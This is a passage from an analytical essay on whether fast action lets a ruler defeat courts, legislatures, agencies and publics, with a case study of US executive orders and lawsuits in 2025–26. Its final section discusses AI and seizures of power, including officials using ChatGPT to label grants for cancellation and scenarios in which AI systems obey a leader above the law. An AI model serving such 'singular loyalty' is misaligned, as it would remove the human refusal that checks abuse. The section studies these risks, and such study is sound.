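The numbers are invented, but they show that a low p only slows the damage, because a ruler who acts often enough can still make many orders useless. The ruler can also raise p, for instance by withdrawing each challenged decree and issuing a near copy. A court can lower p again by forbidding that kind of act instead of striking down decrees one at a time.

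A flood of acts could also lengthen the court's lag. If a court can hear 20 urgent cases a month and receives 30, it will have 60 waiting after six months, which is three months' work. Lind's account of collapse requires this kind of growing lag. Judges can limit it by hearing the most dangerous cases first, settling many similar ones with a single ruling, and sharing the work among courts in different places. The queue is more serious at a supreme court, because there is no second one to share the work.

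Some checks do face a deadline. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration all 190 present voted to end martial law. If the troops had sealed the building sooner, they might have prevented the vote, because the legislature had to gather a majority in one room. Yoon would still have faced the Constitutional Court, which did not have to act that quickly. It removed him from office four months later, and the delay did not weaken its judgment.

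### Closing and reopening

A court that closes for a month can reopen and apply the same law. Institutions can also recover from much longer interruptions. Indira Gandhi governed India under emergency powers from June 1975 to March 1977, jailing opponents and censoring newspapers. Parliament extended its own term, and the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment. Voters removed her in the election held that March, and the next parliament repealed some of her changes to the constitution.

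The election did depend on Gandhi's decision to hold it. Elections follow a calendar only if somebody keeps to it, as Venezuela's overdue vote shows. A ruler cannot hurry an election or make it outdated but can cancel it, and cancelling is easier where the ruler's own ministry runs the vote than where local governments do.

Sharp and Jenkins also argue that plotters who occupy a parliament control its rooms, but its members can meet elsewhere, or call for resistance and join it. They are therefore wary of using human barricades to defend the building, although crowds protected the parliaments in Vilnius and Moscow in 1991. If troops break through, people may conclude that parliament itself has fallen and give up. Losing its chamber may thus harm a legislature mainly by weakening public confidence, whereas an army needs its last bridge to operate.

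### Resistance by not acting

A new ruler needs thousands of people for tasks such as printing decrees, paying the police and guarding prisoners. Non-cooperation means that officials, soldiers, workers or citizens refuse to do these tasks. It suits people who are slow to understand events, because they can begin by not carrying out an unusual order. A treasury clerk can leave a payment unsigned without knowing which ministry the plotters will occupy next.

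The French generals who seized Algiers in April 1961 met this kind of resistance from their own side. They wanted to keep Algeria French and hoped to replace President Charles de Gaulle's government. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding anyone to obey them, and ten million workers in France joined a one-hour strike. In Algeria, according to Sharp and Jenkins, pilots flew two-thirds of the transport aircraft out of the country, and others faked breakdowns. Soldiers stayed in their barracks, and clerks "lost" orders and files. The generals gave up after four days. Issuing orders faster would not have helped them, because the people they relied on were not carrying the orders out.

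Sharp and Jenkins want societies to prepare for this. Under what they call general resistance, people agree beforehand to refuse to cooperate if certain events occur, such as an attempt to abolish the elected legislature or remake the courts. Nobody then has to wait for instructions, so arresting the leaders or cutting the telephones does less harm. The plan resembles the standing orders of Iran's provincial commanders, except that the people carrying it out have no commander.

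Their advice on timing complicates the claim that refusal can wait. They say a coup is usually weakest in its first hours and days, and urge defenders to act immediately. After a few weeks the plotters will probably have won some acceptance. Total non-cooperation then becomes impractical because people have to live through a long struggle, so defenders must choose a few important points at which to resist. Delay does not weaken one person's refusal, but a campaign of refusal achieves more if it starts early.

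The evidence for non-cooperation comes mostly from three successes that Sharp and Jenkins chose, and they acknowledge that similar resistance has failed elsewhere. Their account of Moscow in 1991 suggests that some kinds of refusal matter more than others. Most workers ignored the call for a general strike, although some miners walked out. The heads of the paratroops and the air force refused to join an attack on the Russian parliament, and then the commander of the KGB's elite assault unit refused too. Crowds outside the building may have influenced these officers, but the plotters could have governed longer without the miners than without the troops.

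In Berlin and Algiers, people could refuse the plotters by obeying the lawful government. That choice is less clear in a self-coup, where the leader of the lawful government is the one seizing power. Non-cooperation works only if the ruler needs the people who refuse, and AI may reduce that need.

### The old case for a fast executive

Political theorists have long accepted that one person can act faster than an assembly. Alexander Hamilton defended a single president on these grounds in *The Federalist 70* (1788), writing that decision, activity, secrecy and "dispatch" would mark one person's conduct far more than a group's. He wanted the legislature to be slower because disagreement among its members encourages careful thought and restrains the majority. The constitution therefore deliberately gave the executive a shorter decision cycle.

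Hamilton thought a single executive was safe because people would know whom to blame. Members of an executive council can each say the others overruled them, whereas a single president is "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected". Hamilton was trying to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the constitution, so he had reason to play down the danger. But his point also applies to a seizure of power. A ruler who acts alone can move faster, but everyone else knows whose orders to refuse.

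The political theorist William Scheuerman thinks modern conditions have upset this balance. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), he argues that laws and constitutions are based on assumptions about society, so they go out of date sooner as technology and economic life speed up. Formally amending the American constitution is very slow, and as few as 13 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers can block an amendment. President Franklin Roosevelt declined to seek one for his economic programme, rejecting "the luxury of twenty-year lags". Judges and presidents then make the changes instead, with less public debate. In *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), Scheuerman still argues that acceleration disrupts the "clockwork" of divided government.

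This is a serious argument, but it describes a different process from strategic paralysis. The legislatures Scheuerman describes keep meeting and understand what is happening, but they lose influence over decades because people take urgent business elsewhere. A president who benefits from this does not need to act faster than anyone else on a particular night. Scheuerman also values slowness in a legislature, since members need time to hear different views, and a faster legislature might be a worse check.

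Scheuerman's work is more directly relevant to how rulers justify a seizure. Leaders who want to rewrite a constitution often claim, sometimes correctly, that an emergency leaves no time for parliament. In a 2019 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, Scheuerman discusses John Locke's example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. A ruler who invents or prolongs an emergency can use the same reasoning to exclude other people from the decision. The danger then comes from those people's belief that speed is necessary, which they can question however fast or slowly they work.

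According to a note in *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a Columbia Law Review article, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2010 that the separation of powers had "collapsed". If they are right, someone seizing power would hardly need to outrun courts and legislatures. But Posner and Vermeule think politics and public opinion still restrain the executive, so even on their account the public is a check that does not depend on a quick legal response.

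### Moving first and moving fast

The political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (1999) that American presidents gain an advantage by acting alone. They can change policy by order, often without notice, and leave Congress with a fait accompli. To reverse it, Congress has to pass a bill through committees and both houses, and the president can then veto it. Congress had overridden only about 7% of presidential vetoes when the paper appeared. Members also care more about their own voters than about the power of Congress, so those who like a policy will often accept the way the president imposed it.

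Moe and Howell illustrate the advantage with a model. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100 and the preferences of members of Congress are spread evenly along it, so the median member prefers 50. The president prefers 90, and current policy is at 20. If only Congress can make law, it passes 50, and the president signs because 50 is closer to 90 than 20 is.

Now suppose the president can act first by order and moves policy to 67. A third of the members prefer something at or above 67, and they will vote to uphold a veto of any bill that moves policy down. The order stands, and the president has gained 17 points. But if the president moves policy to 90, every member who prefers a policy below 70 would rather have 50. That is 70% of Congress, enough to override a veto, so the president may end up back at 50.

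The model does not include time, so a president who spent a year drafting the order would do as well as one who wrote it overnight. The advantage comes from moving first, which leaves Congress to act if it wants to undo the order. Speed would help only if Congress could otherwise have forbidden the order in advance.

A constitution can weaken the advantage of speed without making the legislature any faster. In Italy, an emergency decree loses its force from the start unless parliament turns it into law within 60 days, so a deadlocked parliament can defeat it by failing to vote. American presidents similarly need Congress to pass something when they need money. Moe and Howell call this power over spending a trump card, but far from absolute, because presidents can use existing funds or fit requests into large spending bills that members are reluctant to block.

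Moe and Howell expect presidents to gain power slowly, by acting where the law is unclear and avoiding moves that go "too far or too fast". Their theory supports the fear that checks will fail to stop an ambitious executive, but it implies that such an executive should be patient. Their evidence also concerns presidents who still obey courts and leave when their terms end.

### Acts that nobody can undo

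A court that rules an execution unlawful a year later cannot bring the prisoner back. Destroying records, publishing a secret or deporting someone to a country that will not return them can also be hard or impossible to undo. *Who Controls Constitutional Time?*, an essay on the US Supreme Court, says that mass removals and the restructuring of agencies are reversible only in a "thin legal sense". An order can restore an agency's authority, but by then its experienced staff may have taken other jobs.

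This is the strongest reason to think that speed matters against courts, but it differs from Boyd's mechanism because it does not require the judges to be confused. Suppose that each month of delay removes a tenth of what a court could still put right. A ruling after a year would then restore only 28% of the original position, while an order after two weeks would restore about 95%. These figures depend on how long the court takes, and they would be the same if the ruler did nothing else all year.

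Courts can respond before they decide a case by making a temporary order. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended President Barack Obama's Clean Power Plan, a rule on power-station emissions, before the lower courts had finished reviewing it. Chief Justice John Roberts feared that utilities would invest and states would change their plans before the court could rule. The essay treats the suspension as an attempt to keep the court's later judgment from being useless.

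Early orders also have drawbacks. Judges who decide quickly hear less argument, and may see harms that a company can put a price on as more urgent than vague or distant ones. A quick decision can also favour the executive. In 2019 the US Supreme Court let President Trump's administration spend disputed funds on a border wall while the case continued, which allowed construction that later rulings could not fully reverse. A court that acts quickly is a better check only if it uses its speed to preserve the status quo.

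Courts have no army, and Moe and Howell point out that their rulings have little effect unless the executive carries them out. When a local official disobeys, a judge may be able to rely on the national government, but no higher authority can make a president comply. Judges know this and may avoid conflicts they expect to lose. This weakness has little to do with tempo, since a slow ruler can ignore a judgment as easily as a fast one. A judgment can still matter when the ruler rejects it, because banks, police officers and local governments can learn from it which orders they may lawfully refuse. Speed removes that benefit only if they have already done what the ruler wanted before the court decides.

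Delay also lets people get used to a new order. Businesses sign contracts under it, officials accept promotions, and ordinary people may come to fear the disruption of changing back. This takes time, and a ruler cannot shorten it much by deciding faster. Sharp and Jenkins write that plotters need time and effort to consolidate control even if nobody resists. The ruler has a response lag too, between giving the first orders and being able to count on obedience.

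### Knowing when to refuse together

A citizen who refuses alone may go to prison without achieving anything. The political scientist Barry Weingast treats this as the central difficulty in protecting rights. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), he describes policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. He argues that limits on officials last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Officials will do so if they expect enough people to resist a violation together.

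The problem is harder than the one facing officers during a coup, because the ruler can harm some citizens and spare or reward others. Suppose there are two groups and the ruler takes something worth 3 from one of them. Resisting costs each group 1, and it works only if both take part. The injured group gains by resisting if it expects help. The other group has lost nothing yet, so it gains only if it thinks its own turn is coming. If q is the chance that the ruler will take 3 from it next, helping is worthwhile when

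3q > 1, which means q > 1/3.

A ruler who can keep q below a third in everyone else's mind can attack one group after another. This is a good reason to expect coordination to fail, but it favours a slow, selective takeover. If the ruler closes parliament, arrests the opposition and dismisses the judges in one night, almost every group can see at the same time that it might be next, and they all have an obvious day to act. A sudden takeover is therefore probably easier to recognise and resist, if people can still communicate.

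Speed may also help the ruler by leaving people too little time to learn what others intend. Clear rules set in advance reduce this advantage. Everyone can tell when a president stays beyond a fixed term, but people can argue for months about whether a new regulation has gone too far. Sharp and Jenkins propose a list of signals that serves the same purpose, though it would be much less useful against a ruler who avoids every item on it.

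### How exposed each check is

Government agencies are more like an army than courts, legislatures or publics are. They have a chain of command, and they need staff, money and working computer systems every day. An incumbent can dismiss an agency's head without having to act faster than an opponent. A few weeks of confusion can also do lasting harm, because people with rare skills leave and their replacements take years to learn the work. But wrecking the tax office also leaves the incumbent unable to collect taxes, so the incumbent can use speed freely only against agencies whose work is dispensable.

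| Body | What speed can do to it | What speed cannot do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Army command | Make its orders stale, separate its units and destroy forces it cannot replace | Stop units that have standing orders and want to fight on |
| Court | Complete irreversible acts before a ruling, or create a backlog of urgent cases | Change the law that applied to a past act, or make officials ignore a ruling |
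| Legislature | Stop members from meeting, or present them with an act they must assemble a majority to reverse | Produce a vote for new money or laws that the ruler needs |
| Agency | Replace its leaders, lock its systems and scatter experienced staff | Keep its services running without people who know how to run them |
| Public | Strike before people learn what others will do, or cut their communications | Make people accept the new ruler, or make one person's refusal out of date |

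## Fast executive action in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and signed 143 executive orders in his first hundred days, breaking Franklin Roosevelt's record of 99. Several of Trump's allies said they wanted the pace to overwhelm their opponents. The period is therefore a rare case of officeholders applying the argument from speed to courts, a legislature, agencies and the public.

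People disagree about whether any of this was an attempted seizure of power. The administration calls it the lawful use of an electoral mandate, which The White House's *365 WINS IN 365 DAYS* (2026) describes as "resounding". Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist who studies presidential power, called the orders illegal power grabs by design at a University of Michigan teach-in (Center for Political Studies, 2025). The case is relevant to the argument from speed under either view, because a president in a hurry faces the same courts and delays. It is a milder test than a coup, though, because the administration mostly appealed against rulings instead of openly rejecting them.

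### "Flood the zone" and "blitzkrieg"

Commentators had applied Boyd's ideas to Trump ten years earlier. In August 2015 the journalist Josh Marshall compared Trump's success against his Republican rivals to the mobility of Union generals in the American Civil War. Several readers wrote that Boyd explained it better, and Marshall published their letters in Talking Points Memo's *The Way of the Doofus Warrior*. One reader argued that other campaigns had added layers of vetting to avoid gaffes, which gave every response a minimum delay. Trump skipped the vetting, so his rivals were always answering something he had said several tweets earlier. Marshall thought Trump did this by instinct, and was still using the OODA loop to explain him in Talking Points Memo's *Always Attack! Some Thoughts On Politics in a Time of Trumpism* (2023).

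The Federalist, a conservative magazine, used the same theory to predict that Trump would lose. Its article *Military Strategist Explains Why Donald Trump Leads* (2015) agreed that he had disoriented his rivals, but argued that he had the flaws Boyd considered fatal in a fighter. Trump then won the nomination and the presidency. A primary also suits Boyd's theory better than government does, because candidates who respond too late run out of money and drop out. Even in a primary, speed may have mattered less than attention. According to one count cited by The Federalist, CNN gave Trump 78% of its coverage of the Republican campaign in late August 2015.

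Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term, described a simpler mechanism in a 2019 television interview, which the advertising writer Trott quotes. Bannon called the media the real opposition and said it could focus on only one thing at a time. His answer was to "flood the zone" with three things a day, since the media would "bite on one" and the other two would get done. If opponents have the time and staff to contest only one act in three, the other two go through even if the opponents aren't confused about any of them.

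Stephen Miller, the deputy White House chief of staff, reportedly believes that Trump's opponents in general also have limited bandwidth, and told people the goal was to overwhelm them with a blitz of activity, according to *Trump's 'Flood the Zone' strategy leaves opponents gasping in outrage* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star. An unnamed aide quoted in Semafor's *Trump blitzes Washington with intentional flurry* (2025) spoke of "blitzing as much as we can until everyone is just tired". Bannon made the comparison with 1940 in March 2025, when he told the *Washington Post*, "When you're winning, it's like blitzkrieg", in an article excerpted in Goddard's *Trump Keeps His Opponents Off Balance* (2025). The *Post* described a plan to outrun the usual checks and change the country so fast that some effects "could be irreversible even if courts later intervene".

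Not all Republicans accepted that there was a plan. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Trump ally, attributed the flurry of action to "pent up energy" after four years out of office, and Senator Susan Collins of Maine called it "sort of the Elon Musk style". Aides who described a plan said it had taken years to prepare. *In Trump's first term, his orders often went ignored* (Megerian, 2025) reported that officials were obeying this time. Ryan Walker, of the conservative group Heritage Action, credited the choice of acting officials who could push the orders through the agencies. So the fast opening depended on years of preparation, and it is hard to say how much of its effect came from speed and how much from staffing.

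The opening weeks disoriented some opponents. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called them "overwhelming sensory overload". Semafor reported that Democratic leaders were changing the subject of press conferences at the last moment, from the pardons for the Capitol rioters of 6 January 2021 to a freeze on federal funding. The remarks prepared on the pardons were a stale response because reporters had moved on, whereas a lawsuit over the freeze remained useful after the news changed.

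### Orders and lawsuits

The pace of executive orders fell sharply after 2025. Local 10's *THE LIST* (2025) counts 225 orders by 18 December 2025, and States United Democracy Center's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 by 22 October 2026, a difference of only 67 in ten months. States United's average of about 167 a year is therefore about twice the recent rate. The group, which opposes many of the orders, points out that the total already exceeds what Barack Obama or George W. Bush signed in eight years.

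| Period | Executive orders | Orders per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January to 29 April 2025 | 143 | 43 |
| 30 April to 18 December 2025 | 82 | 11 |
| 19 December 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 67 | 7 |

Counts of orders, like counts of bombing targets, are a rough measure of tempo. They leave out proclamations, memoranda and everything agencies do without a new order. Any new president can also act on many campaign promises by signing orders in the first weeks, which raises the early count. The president signed fewer orders in the third period but was not less active, since the raid on Caracas and the war with Iran both came then.

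New lawsuits per month fell by about two-fifths, while orders per month fell by more than four-fifths. The legal website Just Security (2025) was tracking 126 challenges to the administration's actions by 15 March 2025 and 306 by 1 July. The total reached 992 on 3 November 2026 and passed 1,000 later that month (Goodman, *Milestone Crossed*, 2026). New cases averaged about 70 per 30 days up to mid-March 2025, 50 from then until July and 42 since.

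The figures suggest that a shrinking share of the administration's acts went unchallenged, at least among acts that somebody had standing to challenge in court. If opponents had been as short of bandwidth as Miller expected, that share should have grown. States, unions, universities and individuals each hired their own lawyers, so the opposition had no single staff to exhaust. Lee Gelernt of the American Civil Liberties Union told the *New York Times* that the administration wanted opponents to play "Whac-a-Mole" and that they were prepared to. However, the ratio of suits to orders is only a loose guide, because several suits can challenge one act and an order signed in 2025 may lead to lawsuits a year later, when an agency applies it.

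Other trackers give much lower totals because they count differently, so the trend within one tracker is more reliable than any single total. Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Faces Court Battles on Troops, Immigration in 2026* (2025) found at least 211 major challenges in 2025. The Associated Press was following 358 cases in early January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *Legal affairs of the second Trump presidency*.

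### Who wins

Plaintiffs have won some relief in 66% of the cases with a ruling in the federal district courts and in 67% on appeal, according to Goodman's figures in EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026). The figures count temporary orders as wins, and Goodman warns that plaintiffs choose which cases to bring. The rate of illegality among all the administration's acts could therefore be much lower than two-thirds.

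The rate also varies by subject. Plaintiffs won 83% of environmental cases and 71% of those about diversity programmes, though both groups were small. The administration won 51% of cases about the structure and staffing of government, its best result among these categories. Courts therefore gave the least protection to agencies, which were also the most exposed to an incumbent acting quickly. The administration's better record in these cases probably reflects the law more than speed, since presidents have stronger authority over their own officials than over, say, pollution rules set by statute.

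The Supreme Court was much more favorable to the administration. Lawfare's *Litigation Tracker*, which concentrates on national security, listed 371 active cases in November 2026. It recorded 19 times that the justices suspended or threw out a lower court's order, and two that they upheld an order against the administration. Many of the 19 were interim decisions, made before the courts had settled whether the policy was lawful. Such decisions give the executive time, because a policy that a district judge blocks in February and the Supreme Court revives in April can run for a year or more before a final ruling.

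### Six acts and their first court orders

The acts below are among the most prominent of the period and are not a random sample. They are useful to compare because they differ in how easily a court could restore the previous situation.

| Act | Date | Time to first court order against it | Was it undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency | From 20 January 2025 | 18 days | No. It closed on 1 July 2025 |
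| Freeze on federal grants and loans | 27 January 2025 | One day | Mostly. The White House withdrew the memo after two days, but some money stayed blocked |
| Removal flights to El Salvador | 15 March 2025 | Same day | Not by the courts. A prisoner exchange freed the men in July |
| Cancellation of humanities grants | 1 April 2025 | About four months | In law, in May 2026 |
| Worldwide emergency tariffs | 2 April 2025 | 56 days | Yes, in February 2026, though other tariffs replaced them |
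| National Guard deployment to Illinois | 4 October 2025 | Five days | Yes. Trump announced a withdrawal on 31 December |

The time to a court's first order does not reliably predict whether an act will be reversed. The removal flights drew the quickest order and were among the hardest acts to reverse, while the tariffs were in force for more than ten months before they were struck down. Courts also did not slow down as cases accumulated, although Lind's version of collapse would require them to. The Illinois order came three days after the state sued, when judges had hundreds of other challenges before them. The delay seems to have depended mainly on how soon someone sued and whether they asked for emergency relief.

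The funding freeze shows how acting too fast can make an action fail. The White House budget office told agencies on a Monday evening to stop paying grants and loans by five o'clock the next day. The instruction was so broad that officials could not say which programmes it covered. A judge suspended it minutes before the deadline, and the budget office withdrew it on Wednesday. *Presidential Blitzkrieg*, a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, said this gave Trump's opponents a quick victory.

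The government needed only a few hours to complete the deportation flights to El Salvador. Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Judge James Boasberg held a hearing on a Saturday evening and told government lawyers that any planes in the air should turn back. Two had already left, and they continued to El Salvador, where more than 200 Venezuelans entered a high-security prison. Boasberg later opened an inquiry into whether officials had acted in contempt of court, according to Bloomberg Law.

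The courts responded faster the second time, because the surprise removals of 15 March had made judges readier to act overnight. In the early hours of 19 April 2025 the Supreme Court stopped the removal of another group of Venezuelans from Texas, before any lower court had finished with the case. Twelve days earlier the Court had cancelled Boasberg's order because the detainees had sued in the wrong place, but it had also said that detainees must get a chance to challenge their removal.

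The closure of USAID is the clearest success for speed. Trump paused foreign aid on his first day, and staff found the headquarters closed two weeks later. By 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the end of 83% of the agency's programmes. Judges intervened, and the Supreme Court let stand an order to pay contractors for work they had already finished, but the payments did not reopen clinics or bring back staff who had left. That July Congress took back about $8 billion in foreign aid, so part of the legislature agreed with the president's cuts. A slower closure with the same votes in Congress might have had the same result.

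The tariffs were easier to undo because money can be refunded. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs, and he signed an order ending them the same day, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. He also imposed a new worldwide tariff under a different law, and a federal court ruled against that tariff in May. This tactic of replacing an annulled act with a near copy kept tariffs in place. By November importers were one step closer to $166 billion in refunds, according to a Fortune headline, but refunds cannot help a firm that went bankrupt before receiving them.

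### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Until June 2025, a single district judge could forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone in the country. On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to foreign parents. Three days later, a judge in Seattle blocked it nationwide.

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025 by six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that judges probably lack the power to issue such universal orders. An order may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The justices did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful.

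Suppose a policy affects 100,000 people, and 500 of them sue and win in two weeks. Before the decision, the court's order could protect all 100,000. Afterwards, it may protect only the 500, and the other 99,500 must wait until someone sues for them. The court's response lag is unchanged for people with a lawyer but much longer for people without one. This makes Bannon's tactic more likely to work, because each act now needs more than one response.

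Lawyers found ways around much of this. In a class action, a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, and on 10 July, thirteen days after the decision, a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order for affected children across the country. A state can argue that it needs a broad order to protect itself, and the decision left open whether courts can set aside an agency's rule for everybody. But a judge can allow a class action only if the members' claims have enough in common, which is harder to show when officials treat each person differently.

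The decision helped a fast-moving executive, and a ruler benefits more when a court narrows its own powers than when it is too slow to keep up. But the executive's speed did not produce the decision. Lawyers had argued over universal orders for years, and administrations of both parties had complained about them.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars, museums and local projects, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, chose which grants to cancel. They gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked it to say whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to explain briefly why. SDNY Blog, which covers the federal courts in Manhattan, quotes the finding that nobody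 meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense. The officials labelled one grant as related to diversity, equity and inclusion that was for an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, set in the shadow of the Holocaust.

ChatGPT probably saved time. At twenty minutes each, reading 1,400 applications would have taken one person nearly twelve working weeks. But *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that the officials spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Joe Biden, so they could have cancelled almost the same list without reading anything. ChatGPT mainly supplied a reason for each cancellation, and those reasons became a legal liability.

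The humanities groups sued in May 2025, according to CBS News, and Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked some of the cancellations that summer. Michigan Public's *Federal judge rules cuts to humanities grants were 'unlawful'* (2025) reported that a judge in a separate case called the cuts unlawful in August. In her final ruling on 7 May 2026, McMahon held that the cancellations punished people for their viewpoints and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any such classification. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that officials had written the prompt and set the test.

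Thirteen months passed between the letters and the ruling. The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters but not to pay the grants at once, according to RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The ruling did little for researchers who had already given up their projects or taken other jobs. The AI sped up the selection of grants to cut, which was already the quickest part of the process, but the delay that hurt grant holders came from the courts.

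### Whether haste paid

These two years can be read as showing that moving fast worked wherever the harm was hard to reverse. The USAID and removal flight cases support this reading, and so does the case of the inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. Trump dismissed about 17 of them four days after the inauguration, although the law required him to give Congress thirty days' notice and reasons. Their offices had been without them for eight months when a judge found the dismissals unlawful in September 2025. The judge still declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving notice.

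Speed in that case gained the president perhaps thirty days, which mattered less than his power to dismiss the inspectors at all. The flights are different, because a day's notice would have allowed the detainees to reach a judge before departure. Of the cases in this group, they are the best evidence that a fast act can defeat a check even when the people operating it are alert, legally prepared and quick.

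The rival reading is that haste produced weak legal positions and the drive then stalled. *The Risks In Trump's Barrage of Executive Orders*, published the day after the inauguration by Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, predicted this. It warned that the transition team had assembled the orders in a hurry and that many relied on doubtful theories. Representative Gerald Connolly made a similar prediction about the administration's speed: "They're going to screw up, and we're going to pounce when they do."

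Haste explains some of the losses better than others. By October 2026 courts had found in 145 cases that the administration had acted, or probably acted, in an "arbitrary and capricious" way (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026, *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, summarised by EconoTimes). The phrase usually means that an agency failed to give good reasons or ignored something important, which more time would often have fixed. More careful drafting would not have saved the emergency tariffs, because the law did not grant the power to impose them.

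Goodman and colleagues also listed 112 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them, and 60 involving breaches of court orders. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, which saves the government much time. A judge who no longer believes the government's account is likely to demand documents and act sooner. The breaches are more worrying for anyone relying on courts, but most cases in the trackers did not involve one.

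By mid-2026 the blitz of executive orders had stalled, according to MS NOW's *Why Trump's White House executive order blitz stalled out*. The article drew on *New York Times* reporting by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan about memos from Will Scharf, a conservative lawyer and the White House staff secretary. Scharf wrote to the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, about proposals to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, and to invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops domestically. In October 2025 he advised that using the act in Illinois would bring "vigorous litigation potentially obviating any advantage".

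If the memos had any influence, they show that a check can work before the act it is meant to stop. Scharf needed only to expect that a court would eventually rule, even if slowly, and that the lawsuit would be more trouble than the deployment was worth. A ruler cannot avoid an adviser's objection by acting quickly, because the adviser can raise it before the ruler acts. But the memos do not prove that Trump held back for this reason. He may have been more concerned about public opinion, or satisfied with the weaker law he was already using.

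MS NOW is a liberal outlet and its article is commentary, so I would treat "stalled" with some caution. The fall in orders from 43 to 7 a month and the retreat from Illinois fit that description. USAID's closure does not, and the fall in orders could also mean that the administration had already done what it most wanted. "Stalled" seems right about some acts and wrong about others. Speed often worked when an act could be finished in hours or depended only on the president's own staff, but tariffs and troop deployments needed months of enforcement, which gave opponents time to defeat them.

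Haste strained the limited capacity of the administration as well as that of its opponents. Legal Planet observed that the budget office, with about 500 workers, had to turn many hastily drafted orders into guidance while the president was trying to cut the civil servants who would carry it out.

### Belief and compliance

Lowande explains the role of speed differently. Presidents often issue orders that change little, he argues, because the orders please supporters. The 2025 orders were unusual in their volume and pace, which he says were "designed to give you the impression that Trump can do anything". The orders succeed only if courts, businesses and universities act as if the president has the powers he claims. On this account, a fast opening works like a coup plotter's broadcast, by signalling to each listener that everyone else is about to give in.

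Trump's orders against law firms come close to testing the argument from speed. In March 2025 he began issuing orders that punished firms for their clients or lawyers, for instance by barring them from federal buildings. A judge blocked most of the order against Perkins Coie within a week. Eight days later another firm, Paul Weiss, made a deal with the White House to have its order lifted. Nine firms eventually promised about $940 million in free legal work. Four firms sued instead, and all won in the district courts.

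The firms that settled understood the recent ruling and knew from it that a court could help quickly. They seem to have feared that clients with business before the government would leave while the case went on. That fear depends on what clients expect other clients to do, and would have been much the same if the orders had arrived more slowly. The contrast with the firms that fought is imperfect, since firms with fewer corporate clients to lose may have found it easier to fight.

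Lowande concluded that opponents should make the administration spend its energy on enforcement. The president needs only to sign an order that people obey unprompted, but enforcing one they contest takes lawyers, inspectors and months of work. He also thought that news reports of a president steamrolling Washington helped make it true. If so, people who describe the pace as unstoppable add to its effect, whether they admire it or fear it.

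Congress is the hardest body to interpret. It did little to resist in 2025, but agreement with Trump and fear of his voters explain this better than paralysis caused by the tempo of his actions. His party controlled both chambers, and many members supported his aims. Some Republicans complained of confusion, and a few asked for food aid and health research in their states to continue. Together with the Democrats, they had enough votes to stop him, and they had two years in which to do it.

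### An election on a fixed date

Federal law set the midterm elections for 3 November 2026, and the states ran them. A voter who found the first weeks of 2025 bewildering had 21 months to form an opinion. By then, voters also had the war with Iran to judge. An election also does not require a response to any particular act, so the number of acts does not overload it.

The election calendar was one reason for the hurry. National Review reported in 2025 that the administration was moving quickly because the midterms were approaching and it believed voters wanted fast results. Executive Functions noted that every new president tries to do as much as possible in the first eighteen months. A fixed election date can therefore encourage haste early in a term, though it also limits what haste can achieve later.

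The rules of an election are easier to attack than its date. States United reports that many states sued in 2026 over an executive order directing new federal rules for postal ballots. A late rule change is one of the few ways speed could affect an election, because a court ruling after polling day cannot restore a lost vote. The states therefore had good reason to sue early. Because they run the voting, the president also needed their officials to carry out any change.

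A midterm is also a limited remedy. The president stays in office for two more years and can veto what the new Congress passes. The members elected in November take their seats on 3 January 2027, eighteen months after USAID closed.

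## What AI would add to a seizure of power

The officials who used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants worked for a president who already ran the agency, and the software saved them little more than reading time. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI better than the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Their scenarios are the most detailed available, so they are the best test of premise 4, that AI can make a plotter's decision cycle far shorter than that of any check.

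One of the three risk factors they describe is singular loyalty, in which an institution's AI systems obey its leader above everything else, including the law. Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers and clerks who can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with such systems would no longer need their consent. In one scenario, a military rushes to deploy robots during a crisis, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority.

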